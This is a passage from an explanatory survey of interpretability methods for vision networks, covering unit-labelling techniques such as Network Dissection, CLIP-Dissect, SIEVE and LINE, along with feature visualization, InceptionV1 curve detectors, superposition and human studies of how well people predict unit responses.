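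Even the best-scoring units can be poor at classifying whole images. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded how the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" in each of two GoogLeNet networks and a VGG-16 responded to ImageNet photographs. Bus photographs activated the units more strongly on average than other photographs did. But the 2014 study of object detectors had required that at least 75% of a unit's 60 top images show the same thing. None of the three units met that standard, and for at least one of them the figure was zero. The test is slightly too strict, since ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, and a street scene with a bus in it may be labeled as something else.

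Gale and colleagues' clearest example is unit 1199 in one of AlexNet's later layers, where each unit has a single activation for the whole image. Of the 60 images that activated it most strongly, 59 showed monarch butterflies, which makes it an excellent butterfly detector by the 2014 standard. But the test set contained 1,241 images of monarchs, so those 59 were only 5% of them, and another 72 gave an activation of exactly zero. When the threshold is lowered to the point that best balances finding monarchs and excluding other images, more than 99% of the images above it are not monarchs.

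That last figure sounds worse than it is because butterflies were rare, making up about one in 580 of the images. A detector that found all of them and wrongly accepted only 10% of the other images would still be wrong about 98% of the images it accepted. Rarity doesn't explain the missed butterflies, though, because it doesn't make a butterfly any harder to detect.

Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they suggest is that a detector should have some threshold that gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. An IoU just above 0.04 doesn't show that a unit meets either condition, so calling it a "dog unit" is fair only if readers know how weak the claim is.

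### Whether people agree with the labels

Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels for an AlexNet trained on Places. They kept only the units for which new raters accepted the phrase that human annotators had written in 2014, and called these units "interpretable". Raters then saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and judged, yes or no, whether a phrase described most of the patches. According to the longer paper, the raters saw human phrases and automatic labels in random order and didn't know which were which.

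The table gives the results and how many of the interpretable units matched colours, textures and objects. The rest matched materials, parts and scenes.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour | Texture | Object | Human phrase accepted | Automatic label accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
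| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels come closest to the human ones in the last layer. They are much worse in the first layer, which Bau and colleagues attribute to Broden having few words for simple patterns. Textures are still a problem in conv5, where raters accepted 96% of the human phrases for texture units but only 39% of the automatic labels. For object units, they accepted 90% of the human phrases and 75% of the automatic labels.

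These percentages exclude the units that people couldn't interpret. In conv5, 71% of the 194 interpretable units is about 138 units, or 54% of the whole layer. The same calculation for conv1 gives about 21 units, or 22%. The raters also saw only the patches that activated each unit most, so they could tell whether a label fitted those patches, but not whether the unit missed most instances of the concept, as the butterfly unit did.

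The kinds of concept that units match change steadily with depth. Colours and textures account for 55 of the 57 interpretable units in conv1 but only 35 of the 194 in conv5, where more than half match objects. One would expect this because receptive fields grow with depth, and a first-layer unit responds to a patch 11 pixels wide, which rarely contains a recognisable object.

### Counting unique detectors

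The labels in a layer can be summarised by the number of unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layer of each network they tested and found that ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, probably because a scene contains several objects, so object detectors help a network to recognise scenes.

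The training task also affects which kinds of detectors a network develops. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input had no colour. Networks trained without human labels, for example to solve jigsaw puzzles made from images, had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

The count of unique detectors favours large layers, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. When they divided it by the number of units, VGG ranked first instead of ResNet. Widening AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. Either AlexNet can't separate more concepts than this, or more concepts wouldn't help it to classify scenes.

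The count also depends on testing individual units. It fell by 80% when Bau and colleagues instead tested random mixtures of the units in AlexNet's fifth layer.

### What Network Dissection can't find

A unit can respond very selectively to a concept and still receive no label because Broden doesn't include that concept. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would score poorly for "chair" because it would cover too little of any chair. A low IoU is therefore poor evidence that a unit has no clear meaning.

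The score also ignores everything below the top 0.5% of activations. Zhou and colleagues varied this fraction and found that the labels changed with it. At 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but both matched the colour brown best when the threshold was looser. Both labels fit the "horse" unit, which responds somewhat to brown things in general and most strongly to horses. Overall, looser thresholds matched more units to colours and textures, while a stricter one identified fewer objects.

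Retraining also hints that the names are incomplete. When Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places, 139 of the 256 units in the fifth layer kept their labels. Of the 117 that changed, all but 8 moved to a concept that resembled the old one in shape, texture, colour or type of object. One unit switched from white dogs to waterfalls. The two may share a white, streaky texture, but the labels alone don't show that similarity.

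Keeping one label per unit hides polysemantic units, which respond to more than one concept. Unit 225 in one GoogLeNet layer responds to both horses and dogs, and unit 759 in the same layer responds to both white ellipsoids and jets, but Network Dissection would give each unit a single label. The procedure can also miss a concept that several units represent together, which is Fong and Vedaldi's main objection to labelling units one at a time.

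### Replacing pixel labels with CLIP

Adding concepts to Broden takes a lot of work because someone has to outline each one in many images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this by using CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a vector, the other turns text into a vector, and training makes the two vectors similar when the text fits the image. Their inner product therefore measures how well a word describes an image.

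CLIP-Dissect takes a network to study, any set of images and any list of words. It first computes the inner product for every pair of image and word. It then runs the images through the network and averages each unit's activation map, which gives one number per image. Finally, for each unit, it finds the word whose inner products with the images best match the unit's activations.

The authors tried four ways of scoring that match. Plain cosine similarity did poorly, they think because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The score they settled on, called SoftWPMI, is

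score(t) = log Π_x [1 + p(x ∈ B)(p(t | x) − 1)] − λ log p(t)

B is the set of images that strongly activate the unit, and p(x ∈ B) measures how far image x belongs to that set, from 0 to 1. CLIP provides p(t | x), the fit of word t to image x. An image outside B contributes a factor of 1, which leaves the score unchanged. An image fully in B contributes p(t | x), so a poor fit lowers the score. An image with p(x ∈ B) = 0.5 and p(t | x) = 0.4 contributes 1 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 1) = 0.7. The last term, with a constant λ, penalises words that fit almost any image.

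To test the labels, Oikarinen and Weng used the final layer of a classifier, where each output stands for one class and the correct name is known. For a ResNet-18 trained on Places, 267 class names also appear in Broden. CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58.05% of these outputs, against 43.82% for Network Dissection, even though both used Broden's images and words and Network Dissection also used its outlines. The comparison is useful, but these outputs are an easy case for any labelling method because training forces each one to respond to one named class, whereas a hidden unit may not correspond to any word.

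CLIP-Dissect had to rely on people's judgement to evaluate its labels for hidden units. In a check of 500 randomly chosen units, the labels were a good match for 65.5% on average. The method chooses each label using the same images it used to record the activations, and doesn't test the labels on new images.

The method can still only choose words from its list, but adding a word takes almost no work. In one test, it labelled the final-layer outputs of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and a language model was used to measure how similar the labels were to the true class names. The average similarity was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000 and 0.97 when the list consisted of the class names themselves. The method is also fast, labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes.

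The mean doesn't show where the unit responds, so CLIP-Dissect can't use outlines, as Network Dissection does, to tell a dog unit from a grass unit when dogs and grass always appear together. Oikarinen and Weng also found that CLIP-Dissect sometimes gave a unit a label that was too abstract.

Another problem is that some word always has the highest score, even for a unit with no clear meaning. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, cite a user study of CLIP-Dissect in which 20–30% of units had no simple label. They therefore kept only units that scored above the average for their layer. They studied a ResNet-50 and four vision transformers, a newer type of network that can use information from the whole image in its first layer. Most of the remaining labels were ordinary words, but the list of the 20,000 most common English words also produced "firefox", "slashdot"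 and "aaa".

The ResNet-50 results support the earlier finding about depth without relying on Broden's vocabulary. Colours were the most important labels early in the network, textures and materials in the middle, and objects towards the end. The transformers followed much the same order, which would be surprising if growing receptive fields fully explained that order.

### Testing labels on new images

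A label that comes from a unit's top images may describe something those images happen to share. The natural test is to check whether new pictures of the concept activate the unit. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 do this, but they differ in where the pictures come from and what standard is used to judge the label.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, use an ontology, a structured hierarchy of concepts that they draw from Wikipedia. Their images come from SUN2012, a scene dataset in which people have listed the objects in each picture, so the method needs object names but no outlines. For each unit, they form a positive set P of images that produce at least 80% of its maximum activation, and a negative set N of images that produce at most 20%. A program then searches the ontology for a description that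 fits the positive images and not the negative ones. Its score is

coverage = (positive images that fit + negative images that don't fit) / |P ∪ N|

If 9 of 10 positive images contain snow and 38 of 40 negative images don't, "snow" has a coverage of (9 + 38)/50 = 0.94. High coverage alone is weak evidence for a label, because the measure can mislead when the negative set is much larger than the positive one. With 10 positive and 490 negative images, for example, a concept that appears in none of them has a coverage of 490/500 = 0.98.

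The test on new images is more informative. For each label, the authors collected up to 100 pictures from Google Images and set some aside to check the label. They confirmed it if at least 80% of those pictures activated the unit. In an InceptionV3 network they had retrained on ten kinds of scene, they confirmed 32 of 64 labels. For 29 of those 32, a statistical test on the remaining pictures showed that images of the concept activated the unit significantly more than images for other labels. The 64 units were in a dense layer near the output, where each unit produces one number per image, so the result doesn't directly concern convolutional channels.

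Confirmation is also a weak standard here. The "fence" unit activated on 98.75% of the pictures of fences, but also on 77.85% of the pictures for other labels. The "crosswalk" unit was much more selective, activating on 81.25% of its own pictures and 23.42% of the others. The rates for other labels may be so high because "activated" seems to mean little more than an output above zero. Sen Sarma and colleagues report a median activation of zero on those pictures for every unit that fewer than half of them activated, and a median above zero for all the other units. Six of the 32 confirmed units also share the label "snowy mountain", so there are fewer distinct concepts than confirmed units.

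Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use a stricter definition of activation and generate their test images. Their method, SIEVE, needs a set of unlabelled images, a list of words, CLIP and a text-to-image model. SIEVE works mainly on the layer just before the output. In a ResNet, this layer holds the average of each channel in the last convolutional layer, so its values are mean-pooled activations of convolutional units.

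SIEVE first removes units that have no clear preference. It divides the 99th percentile of a unit's activations by their median and drops the unit if the ratio is below a threshold of 10. For each remaining unit, it takes the 20 images that activate it most, crops them to the region of highest activation, and groups similar crops. CLIP then proposes two words or phrases for each group, so a polysemantic unit can have several labels. Finally, the image generator makes pictures of each proposed concept, and SIEVE computes the activation rate, which is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the original images did.

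For one unit, "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 98% and "small round beards" had a rate of 26%, although both descriptions came from the unit's top images. An unrelated picture should pass this test about 1% of the time, assuming generated pictures activate the unit as ordinary ones do, so a high rate is much stronger evidence of a match here than in the concept induction study.

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, SIEVE's labels had a mean activation rate of 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this gain is automatic, because SIEVE discards every label whose rate is below the initial average and then recalculates the mean from the labels that are left. Without this filter, Ji and colleagues report 72.87%, which is a fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect, although it still benefits from dropping the least selective units at the start. For final-layer outputs, where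 the true names are known, SIEVE and CLIP-Dissect were about equally accurate. The verification step seems to be better at removing bad labels than at finding good ones, which is still useful to anyone relying on the remaining labels.

The test also depends on what images the generator can produce. Ji and colleagues tested a network trained on satellite photographs, which look very different from the generated images. The mean activation rate was 75.45%, compared with 84.40% for the same architecture trained on Places.

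*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses generated pictures both to search for a unit's label and to test it. The method needs only the unit's activations, a language model and an image generator. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. In each round, the language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new description, and the image generator produces five pictures of it. The unit's mean activation on those pictures is the description's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general description based on the top three. The description with the highest score becomes the label.

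For one unit, LINE's early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell". Later rounds produced "weightlifting", which scored higher, but the final summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower than "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the winning labels weren't in the starting vocabulary. Because LINE moves towards whatever activates the unit most, it may explore only one of the things that a polysemantic unit responds to.

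Its main test is a benchmark called CoSy, which generates pictures from a label and compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on control images. The score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control image does, so guessing gives 0.5. Across 100 units from each of six networks, LINE averaged 0.95 and CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.84.

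LINE has an advantage in this test too, because it chooses labels by their scores on generated pictures, and CoSy uses the same image generator. When LINE used a different generator, its CoSy scores fell but remained above those of the other methods. Another test used an image-editing model to remove the concept from real photographs. Removing a volcano from one picture and a steam train from another reduced the activations of the matching units almost to zero. In other cases, the editing failed or left artefacts, which makes a change in activation hard to interpret.

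In a test without generated images, Zaigrajew and colleagues used a model similar to CLIP to measure how well a unit's label fitted each image in a dataset, then computed the correlation between this fit and the unit's activation. LINE had the highest average correlation of the four methods, but it was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect. So a label can reliably pick out pictures that activate a unit strongly while predicting almost nothing about how the unit's activation varies over ordinary images.

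## What makes a unit or a direction respond

A label sums up a detector in a word or two. Researchers can also look at the inputs that make it respond. They can search a dataset, compute an image that produces a high activation, or draw test images and measure the response. These methods need only the projection, so they work for any direction as well as for single units. Each method can miss things that another would catch.

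### Images from a dataset

The simplest method is to look at the images with the highest scores, as Zhou and colleagues did in 2014. Because the images are real, the response to them occurs in practice.

When two things often occur together, as dogs and grass do, the images that activate a unit most don't reveal which one it responds to. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit sensitive to feathers, whose top images would probably show whole birds against greenery or blue sky. Cropping the images to the unit's receptive field helps, but the crop often still includes a beak along with the feathers.

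The top images are also a tiny and unusual part of the dataset. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so a page of nine shows about one in every 140,000. Images that activate the unit to half its maximum might show something else entirely. Sampling images at many levels of activation helps with this, and Fong and Vedaldi likewise recommend looking at non-maximal examples. But sampling can't reveal a response to something that the dataset doesn't contain.

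### Images made by optimization

Feature visualization makes an image instead of searching for one. The network's weights stay fixed while the pixels change. Starting from random noise, a program calculates how the detector's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this many times. For a direction u and an image I with activation vectors x_p(I) at N positions, the objective is

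I* = argmax_I [ (1/N) Σ_p u · x_p(I) − λ R(I) ]

R(I) is a regularizer, a penalty on images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) write the objective for a single unit as its activation minus a penalty. This objective extends easily to a direction because the derivative of a projection is the weighted sum of the units' derivatives.

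Optimizing an image to activate a unit without using a regularizer usually produces an image full of noise and fine patterns that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to people. *Feature Visualization* attributes this partly to strides and pooling, which create checkerboard patterns in the derivatives.

Adding a regularizer can change which of two images scores higher. Suppose the small edge kernel, with −1 in its left column and +1 in its right, is applied to images four columns wide with pixel values between 0 and 9. Stripes with columns 0, 9, 0, 9 contain two edges from dark to bright and give a mean activation of 12 after the ReLU. A single edge, with columns 0, 0, 9, 9, gives a mean of only 6, so the stripes score higher without a regularizer. If R is the total variation, which here is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels along a row, it is 27 for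 the stripes and 9 for the edge. With λ = 0.5, the stripes then score 12 − 13.5 = −1.5 and the edge scores 6 − 4.5 = 1.5.

A smooth ramp, 0, 3, 6, 9, also scores 1.5, and a penalty on squared differences would favour it over the sharp edge. So the resulting picture depends on the regularizer as well as the unit.

Regularizers used in synthesizing an image that activates a unit have side effects. Penalties on fine detail suppress noise but also discourage legitimate edges. Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes build up. A third is to restrict the search to images that a generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic results, but it may be unclear whether a given detail came from the unit or from the generative model.

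Most of this work used InceptionV1. When Zimmermann and colleagues applied the method to other networks in 2023, they found that its usual settings didn't carry over. In extreme cases, even two units in the same layer needed different settings.

A single optimized image can also mix up the different kinds of input that activate a unit. A unit for bell peppers has to respond to both red and green ones, so one part of the image may develop towards a red pepper and another towards a green one. To separate the kinds of input, Nguyen and colleagues sort images that activate the unit into ten clusters by their activations in the network, average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and start one optimization from each average. For the "grocery store" output of an AlexNet-like network, this produced separate pictures of shelves of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen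 from the car park. The clustering always returns ten groups, so the number of pictures isn't evidence of how varied the unit's inputs are.

*Feature Visualization* optimizes several images together and adds a term that rewards differences between them. According to the article, this term can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. Optimized images show what activates a detector most, but not what activates it moderately.

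### Drawn stimuli and tuning curves

A researcher who draws the test images knows exactly what is in them. The researcher can vary one property, such as the angle of a line, and plot the activation against it to get a tuning curve. This method comes from the study of vision in animals. For example, if one side of an edge is black and the other has brightness c, the activation of the edge kernel is 2c when the bright side is on the right and 0 when it is on the left.

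Tuning curves cover moderate and weak responses, which the other methods tend to neglect, but they only test properties that somebody thought to vary. Varying two properties over 50 values each takes 2,500 images, and varying five takes more than 300 million. Complex things are also harder to draw. Olah and colleagues suggest testing a dog-head unit by rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles, but a model of one dog covers little of the variation among dogs.

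### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Researchers have studied few units in vision networks as closely as a family of ten in mixed3b, a fairly early layer of InceptionV1. These units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that they really are curve detectors:

1. Images optimized to activate the units reliably contain curves.
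2. The ImageNet images that activate a unit strongly show curves at the expected orientation. Those that activate it moderately tend to show less perfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle.
3. Drawn curves activate each unit only near its preferred orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners don't activate it strongly.
4. If someone gradually rotates an image that activates one unit, that unit's activation fades and the unit for the next orientation takes over.
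5. The weights leading into the units amount to a recognisable procedure for finding curves.
6. The later units that rely on them respond to things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Units with hand-written weights based on this procedure behave much like the originals.

Optimizing an image to activate a unit gives evidence of a causal link between the image's features and the unit's response. The claim that everything in the image is there to raise the activation is slightly too strong, because the regularizer also shapes the image. But a regularizer that penalizes noise has no obvious reason to produce curves at ten different orientations, so this is only a minor objection for units whose optimized images show those curves.

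The same team later measured one of the ten, unit 379, in much more detail. It is active at only about 11% of positions across the dataset. Its average value before the ReLU is around −200, so it is usually far from responding. Among the positive values, stronger activations are exponentially rarer.

To find out what these activations correspond to, a member of the team classified more than 800 image patches by hand as curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation, or unrelated. He had drawn the same number of patches from each range of activation, and he did not see the activations as he classified them. When the unit responded strongly, the patch nearly always contained a curve of the right kind. But most of the patches in the dataset that he would have classified as curves probably activate the unit weakly or not at all.

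A unit's strong activations can all come from curves even when most curves activate it weakly or not at all, because weak activations are much more common than strong ones. Suppose 1,000 patches produce a strong activation and all of them are curves, while a million produce a weak one or none and 1% of those are labelled as curves. Then 10,000 of the 11,000 labelled curves are in the weak group, even if many of those labels are mistakes. Gale and colleagues' butterfly unit showed a similar pattern. Nearly all its top images were butterflies, but it missed many others.

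The team argues that counting patches gives too much importance to cases where the unit barely responds, so it prefers to weight each case by its activation. For instance, if a unit has an activation of 100 in 1% of cases and 5 in another 10%, the strong cases contribute 1 to its average and the weak ones only 0.5. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's output.

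The team attributes the remainder to noise and labelling errors. When they visualized which units in the previous layer had contributed to an activation, they found faint curves in many of the "unrelated" patches. But this check is somewhat circular because the inputs to unit 379 include many smaller curve detectors. A picture of what contributed to its activation will therefore tend to contain curves whatever the photograph shows.

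The drawn stimuli give clearer results. Some simple drawings of curves activated the units up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Each unit's activation forms a bell shape around its preferred orientation. Together the units cover nearly all orientations, and other units partly fill the few gaps. The units respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness make little difference. Tighter curves activate a unit over a wider range of orientations because they contain more orientations themselves.

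A straight edge, which is in effect a curve of infinite radius, still produces a partial response in a narrow range of orientations. The team also drew angles to check that the units weren't responding to any shape with the right orientation. An angle activated a unit when one of its two sides lined up with the preferred curve, and most strongly when both did. Rounding the corner raised the activation further, which is good evidence that the units prefer curves to other shapes with similar orientations. The same experiments showed that the units are fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations.

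The weights explain much of how a curve detector responds. Many of its inputs come from a smaller, earlier set of curve detectors, through 5 × 5 grids of weights. When an earlier detector has a similar orientation, the positive weights lie along the curve, so the later unit adds up short pieces of curve in the right places. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights there. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this pattern to build curve detectors with weights chosen by hand. These responded much like the trained units to drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations, which shows that the pattern is enough to detect curves, but they handled different colours and textures less well.

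None of this evidence rules out a rare second kind of stimulus, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge. If one in a thousand patches belonged to such a kind, the hand-sorted sample of 800 would have missed it about 45% of the time. Optimization finds the strongest stimulus, and the drawings covered only curves and related shapes. Reading the weights is the best check, since a second stimulus would have to reach the unit through them, but the team doesn't understand the role of many smaller weights. Still, the evidence suggests that any other stimulus is either rare or produces weaker activations.

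These results come from one trained network, and a copy of it can behave differently. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders, which find directions without labels, to search for further curve features. According to its footnotes, this work needed a corrected PyTorch version of the network because small differences in one normalisation layer significantly changed the network's behaviour.

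### A detector nobody expected

High-low frequency detectors are a less obvious feature for a vision network to have than curve detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes them as a family of units that respond to a transition from high to low spatial frequency in a particular direction, with fine detail on one side and smooth or blurred areas on the other. Olah and colleagues think they help the network find the edges of objects, especially when the background is out of focus. They found such units in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet as well as in InceptionV1, though they call their evidence for similar features across networks anecdotal.

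Most of the tests for curve detectors also work for these units once someone has guessed what they detect, with drawings of blurred and detailed regions replacing the drawings of curves.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, usually written 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimized to activate it show cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, not as a single shiny, rounded shape with two eyes or headlights. Olah and colleagues therefore conclude that the unit is polysemantic and does not detect a subtle shared feature.

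A unit can respond to varied inputs without being polysemantic. In InceptionV1, some units detect dog heads facing left and others detect dog heads facing right. These two groups inhibit each other, and later units respond to both orientations, which "dog head" covers. Whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends on whether people have a concept that covers all its inputs, so the distinction partly concerns human language.

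Polysemantic units make a network much harder to follow. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them could represent 25 different connections. The images that activate a polysemantic unit most strongly may also not show everything it responds to. If cars activate 4e:55 slightly less than cats do, a page of its top nine images might contain only cats.

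Olah and colleagues found a clue to why some units respond to unrelated things. Layer mixed4c has a car detector that looks quite pure, with weights that favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate car unit. Since the network had already separated cars from dogs, the mixing can't be due to a failure to distinguish them. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it lets the network store more features than it has units.

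### Three features in two units

A layer with two units is enough to show how superposition works. Such a layer could store feature A along (1, 0), feature B along (0, 1) and feature C along (1, 1)/√2. When only one feature is present, at strength 1, the units output (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and about (0.71, 0.71) for C.

| Feature present | Activation vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Projection on C's direction |
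| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| C | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |

Unit 1 responds to both A and C, so it is polysemantic. Switching from units to directions doesn't solve this by itself, because A and B each have a projection of 0.71 on C's direction. With a threshold of 0.8, each detector responds to a single feature, but only while the features appear alone and at the same strength. At strength 1.5, A's projection on C's direction is 1.06, which is above the threshold.

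If A and B are both present, the activation vector is (1, 1). C would produce the same vector at strength 1.41, so no later layer can distinguish the two cases. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, a point Olah and colleagues make about cars and dogs.

A later layer can sometimes detect a feature better by reading it along a direction (the decoding direction) that differs from the one along which the network stores it (the encoding direction). The activations move along (1, 0) when A becomes stronger, but the weights (1, −1) give 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, and a ReLU then leaves only A.

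The overlap in this example is unusually large because three directions in a plane have to be fairly close together. A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. With 512 units, the cosine between two randomly chosen directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04, compared with the 0.71 above. Each feature then adds only a little to the readings of the others, although these small overlaps can add up if many features are present at once.

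### Whether people can predict a unit's response

If top images or optimized images convey what a unit detects, people who have seen them should be able to predict how it will respond to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on units of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In the main experiment, ten participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that gave its lowest activations. They then had to say which of two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom, activated it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

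Participants were right 82% of the time (± 4) with optimized images as examples and 92% of the time (± 2) with natural photographs. They also answered faster and more confidently with photographs. Without any examples, they were close to chance. A second experiment with 23 people found the same advantage for photographs, and experts on these networks did no better than lay people. Showing just one strongly activating image reduced accuracy to 73% for photographs and about 65% for optimized images, so the common practice of printing one picture per unit omits useful information.

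Units the researchers picked for being easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen units, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This partly addresses the concern that published examples are unrepresentative.

The comparison favours photographs in one respect. If a feather unit's top images mostly show birds against the sky, a participant can choose the new picture with a bird and sky in it without knowing that the unit responds to feathers. Features that merely accompany the cause of the response therefore help in this test, although optimization aims to remove them. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are meant to predict behaviour on natural images, which is reasonable if prediction is the only goal.

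Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test in which knowing what makes a unit respond should matter more. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a different 90 × 90 pixel square covered. One square was placed to reduce the activation as much as possible, and the other to reduce it as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, the right answer is the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

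Participants who saw optimized images were right about 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs with everything but the important patch blurred were right 66–67% of the time. Participants who saw no examples reached 60%, and choosing the copy that leaves the main object uncovered gives about 63%. So photographs lost their advantage in this test without optimized images gaining one, and no kind of example helped much. The squares covered about a sixth of a typical 224-pixel image, so the results don't show whether people understood finer details.

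Both experiments used photographs from the extremes of each unit's activation range. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the first kind of test with 767 units from nine networks. In the easy version, people scored around 80% with photographs as examples, and they did no better on units from newer and larger networks than on units from InceptionV1. Zimmermann's team then made the task harder for two of the networks, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet trained with CLIP, by choosing the new photographs from less extreme parts of the range, starting at the 99th percentile for the strongly activating one.

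An activation at the 99th percentile is still strong, since only one image in a hundred gives a higher one. Yet accuracy there fell sharply with photographs as examples and almost to chance with optimized images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers used only photographs as examples. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes didn't reliably stay easy. The activations formed one continuous distribution without a second peak, so there was no sign that the less extreme photographs activated the units for a separate reason.

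A single peak doesn't rule out two overlapping kinds of stimulus, so some of the difficulty could still come from polysemantic units. It could also come from photographs in which the right feature is small or faint, as with the weak curves that even a specialist had trouble spotting. In either case, people's success with extreme images is weak evidence that they understand a unit over the rest of its range.

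Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Klindt and colleagues use an automated interpretability index instead.

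## Learning a direction from labelled examples

The methods so far start with a unit or a direction and look for its meaning. A researcher who already has a concept in mind can instead collect labelled images and learn the weights that detect it. Net2Vec learns one weight per unit. A CAV comes from a boundary between two sets of activations.

### Net2Vec's two tasks

Fong and Vedaldi argued that at least some concepts must involve several units, because a layer has a few hundred units and a network probably has to represent many more concepts than that to interpret a complex scene. They tested this mainly on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using Broden's images and labels.

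For each concept, Net2Vec learns one set of weights for outlining it and another for deciding whether an image contains it. For outlines, the weights combine the units' thresholded maps into the value M described earlier, which lies between 0 and 1 at each position. The yes-or-no answer comes from each unit's average over the H × W positions:

f = σ(b + Σ_k w_k · (1/HW) Σ_i,j A_k(i, j))

Training adjusts the segmentation weights to minimise a cross-entropy loss, which is small when M is near 1 on the concept's pixels and near 0 on the others. With y = 1 for a pixel that carries the concept's label and y = 0 for any other pixel, each pixel contributes

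−[α · y · log M + (1 − α)(1 − y) log(1 − M)]

and the loss adds this up over the pixels and averages over the images. (The published formula omits the logarithms, but Fong and Vedaldi call it a binary cross entropy, which includes them.) The constant α is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept covers. If dogs cover 10% of the average dog picture, a dog pixel has a weight of 0.9 and any other pixel a weight of 0.1, so the two groups have the same total weight. Without this correction, an empty mask would have a fairly low loss for any small concept.

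The classification loss is the ordinary cross entropy, −[y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f)], where y is now a label for the whole image. Training draws images with and without the concept equally often.

Net2Vec trains and scores the segmentation weights only on images that contain the concept, so a "dog" mask is not penalized for activating on images without dogs. Network Dissection's IoU counts many of these false positives. A high IoU in Net2Vec means that the mask locates the dog in images that contain one. Only the classification task tests whether the weights can distinguish those images from others.

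### Combinations against the best single unit

For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi picked the best single unit on the training images and compared it with the learned combination on new images. The table shows how often the combination did at least as well.

| Layer | Segmentation (682 concepts) | Classification (1,189 concepts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
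| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Ties count in favour of the combination, but the average gains were large. Combinations outperformed single units by up to a factor of four, even for concepts as simple as colours.

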